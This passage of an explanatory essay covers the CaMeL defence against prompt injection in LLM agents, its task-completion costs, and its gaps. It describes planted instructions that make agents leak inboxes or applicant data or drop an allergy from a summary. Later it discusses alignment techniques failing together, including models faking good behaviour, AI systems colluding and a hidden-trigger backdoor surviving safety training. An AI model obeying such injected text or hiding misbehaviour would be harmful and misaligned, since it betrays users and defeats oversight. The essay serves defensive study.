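1. The privileged model sees only this request. It writes a short program that fetches the email, asks the quarantined model for Bob's address, and sends the reminder there.
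2. CaMeL's interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and tags it as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model reads the email and returns an address.
4. The interpreter tags the address as untrusted too, because it came from the email. The privileged model never sees it.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy. If the user already trusts the address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the interpreter asks the user.

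Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a thief. The quarantined model can't forward anything, and the program has no step that does. The thief might do better by writing that Bob has a new address. The quarantined model would then return the thief's address, and Willison's original design would have sent the message there. CaMeL's policy check blocks the message unless the user approves the strange address.

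*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the main guarantee as *control-flow integrity*. The user's request and other trusted information determine the plan, and the agent can't take a step outside it. An outsider's text can't add a branch to the plan, but it can affect which branch the agent follows. If the plan is to write to Bob only when the email mentions a cancellation, a false cancellation will trigger that message. The policies separately protect the data that passes through permitted steps.

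This works only if the user's request is trustworthy and an attacker doesn't control the interpreter, the policies or the privileged model. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the initial request as a gap in the design. A user who pastes a paragraph from a web page into the request exposes the privileged model to text written by an outsider.

### What the protection costs

The privileged model has to write the whole plan before any model reads the email. It can't plan for a request such as "do whatever Bob asks", and developers must tell it in advance what format each tool's output will have. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on 112 multi-step professional tasks, using teams of agents and five models. CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest models, so the loss may shrink as models improve.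 However, they ran CaMeL without any policies. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that switching on the policy checks halves the number of tasks CaMeL completes in a set of banking tests.

*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing design, ran CaMeL on AgentDojo, a widely used set of prompt injection tests. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the competing design. The test required changes to CaMeL's published code, which may have reduced the number of tasks it completed.

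Newly written attacks gave a slightly different result in *The Devil is in the Context* (2026). They succeeded 17.5% of the time against an undefended agent and 2.5% of the time against an agent using CaMeL, which completed 27.5% of its tasks. With another defence, PromptArmor, 7.5% of the attacks succeeded, but the agent completed 90% of its tasks. These percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL's 2.5% may be a single attack. PromptArmor might suit an agent that books meeting rooms. For an agent that opens patient records, a company might choose CaMeL and accept that most tasks will fail, or decide not to use an agent.

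A company using a recent model could also ask whether it still needs CaMeL. In one of Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without CaMeL. They caution that these attacks may have been too weak, since attackers who adapted their methods in a larger exercise had some success against every leading model they tried.

### What CaMeL leaves uncovered

An attacker who can't change the agent's plan may still change what it writes. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of an agent that reads a calendar and emails a summary to John. Text hidden in a calendar entry can't change who receives the email, but it can change the summary. At the records company, a doctor might ask for a summary of a clinic's message, and a line hidden in the message could make the agent leave out an allergy. The agent would break no rule,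 because it has permission to show the doctor a summary.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) describes a related design that lets some information through to the privileged model, but only as numbers, yes-or-no answers or choices from a fixed list. A yes-or-no answer can't contain an instruction, but an attacker may still be able to change it from "no" to "yes", which matters if, for example, the question was whether a patient has an allergy.

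The policies also depend on people to write and update them, and on users to read the requests for approval. Willison worries that users who see such requests constantly will start approving everything. A user who has approved 200 harmless emails this month may approve one to the thief without looking closely, and CaMeL will then send it.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in the tracking of tags. Suppose a program sets a marker to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a customer's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the line that changes the marker never runs, so CaMeL doesn't tag the marker as secret. If the program then sends an email only when the marker is "yes", the email reveals to its recipient that the balance is high. An attacker who can't write the plan could exploit this only if the privileged model produced such a program by accident. CaMeL has no mathematical proof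 that its tracking is sound. Garby and colleagues built an alternative with machine-checked proofs, but two of 1,296 attacks on it still succeeded.

The guarantee for one agent doesn't extend to a team of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a coordinating agent to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. A second agent read the applicants' details from a database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email those details to an outside address. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to a third agent that sends messages. The third agent's privileged model treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it added a step that emailed the data to the outside address. All three agents were running CaMeL, and none of them broke its own rules.

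Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, any team of two or more agents is vulnerable to this attack if one of its tools returns untrusted data. In their tests, attacks on teams succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% with it. When they made agents pass outsiders' data to each other through a separate channel, no attack succeeded. On the professional tasks, this reduced the share of work completed by a further 3.2 percentage points.

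### Would alignment techniques fail together?

CaMeL protects the privileged model from outsiders, but it can't correct harmful tendencies the model acquired in training. The interpreter would carry out a harmful plan that complied with the policies. Developers try to prevent such tendencies with *alignment* techniques, meant to make a model behave as people intend. Since no technique is fully reliable, developers increasingly combine several. Dung and Mai (2025) ask in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* whether the techniques would all fail under the same conditions.

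A single technique that fails 1% of the time leaves a 1% risk. If ten techniques each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. But if the ten always fail together, the risk is 10%, which is worse than using the first technique alone. The covariance formula for intrusion detectors covers failures that are partly correlated.

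Dung and Mai then examine seven techniques:

- *Human feedback* trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- *AI feedback* uses another model's ratings, based on written principles.
- *Weak-to-strong* training has a weaker supervisor teach a stronger model.
- *Debate* has two AI systems argue before a human judge.
- *Representation engineering* finds and alters a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.
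- *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals.
- *Iterated amplification* has a person split hard tasks among weaker AI systems and trains a stronger one on the results.

They compare these with seven conditions that could cause a technique to fail:

| Condition | Techniques that it may defeat |
|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost or the loss of performance | Scientist AI, iterated amplification |
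| Abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Models learn early on to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Training on a narrow bad task causes broad misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
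| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

The table leaves out three combinations that Dung and Mai marked as unclear. Dung and Mai are also inconsistent about iterated amplification. In their own table, they mark it as not prone to faked good behaviour or collusion, but in the text they write that it may be prone to both.

The three techniques that are easiest to add to current training methods (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong) share five of the seven failure conditions. Dung and Mai conclude that relying on these three alone carries high risk. They recommend favouring techniques that fail under different conditions, even if each one is less reliable by itself. Debate and representation engineering look like a good pair because only the last condition clearly makes both fail, though nobody has yet shown that debate works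 in practice.

Developers could object that a shared condition is much weaker evidence than a measured rate of joint failure. Two techniques may both be vulnerable to models that fake good behaviour, yet one might catch 90% of such models and the other only 10%. The table also doesn't show how likely any of the conditions is. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and want experiments to test it. They cite one experiment, a 2024 study by Hubinger and colleagues, in which three standard kinds of safety training together failed to remove a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave.

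Even so, the multiplication would be invalid if one likely condition defeated every technique, just as it is when a faulty update from a shared supplier disables layers of defence together. Dung and Mai left monitoring and similar safeguards out of their comparison but consider them promising additions. A daily cap on the records the email agent can send, like the one suggested for the company's databases, would work the same way however the model was trained, unless the model found a flaw in the cap.
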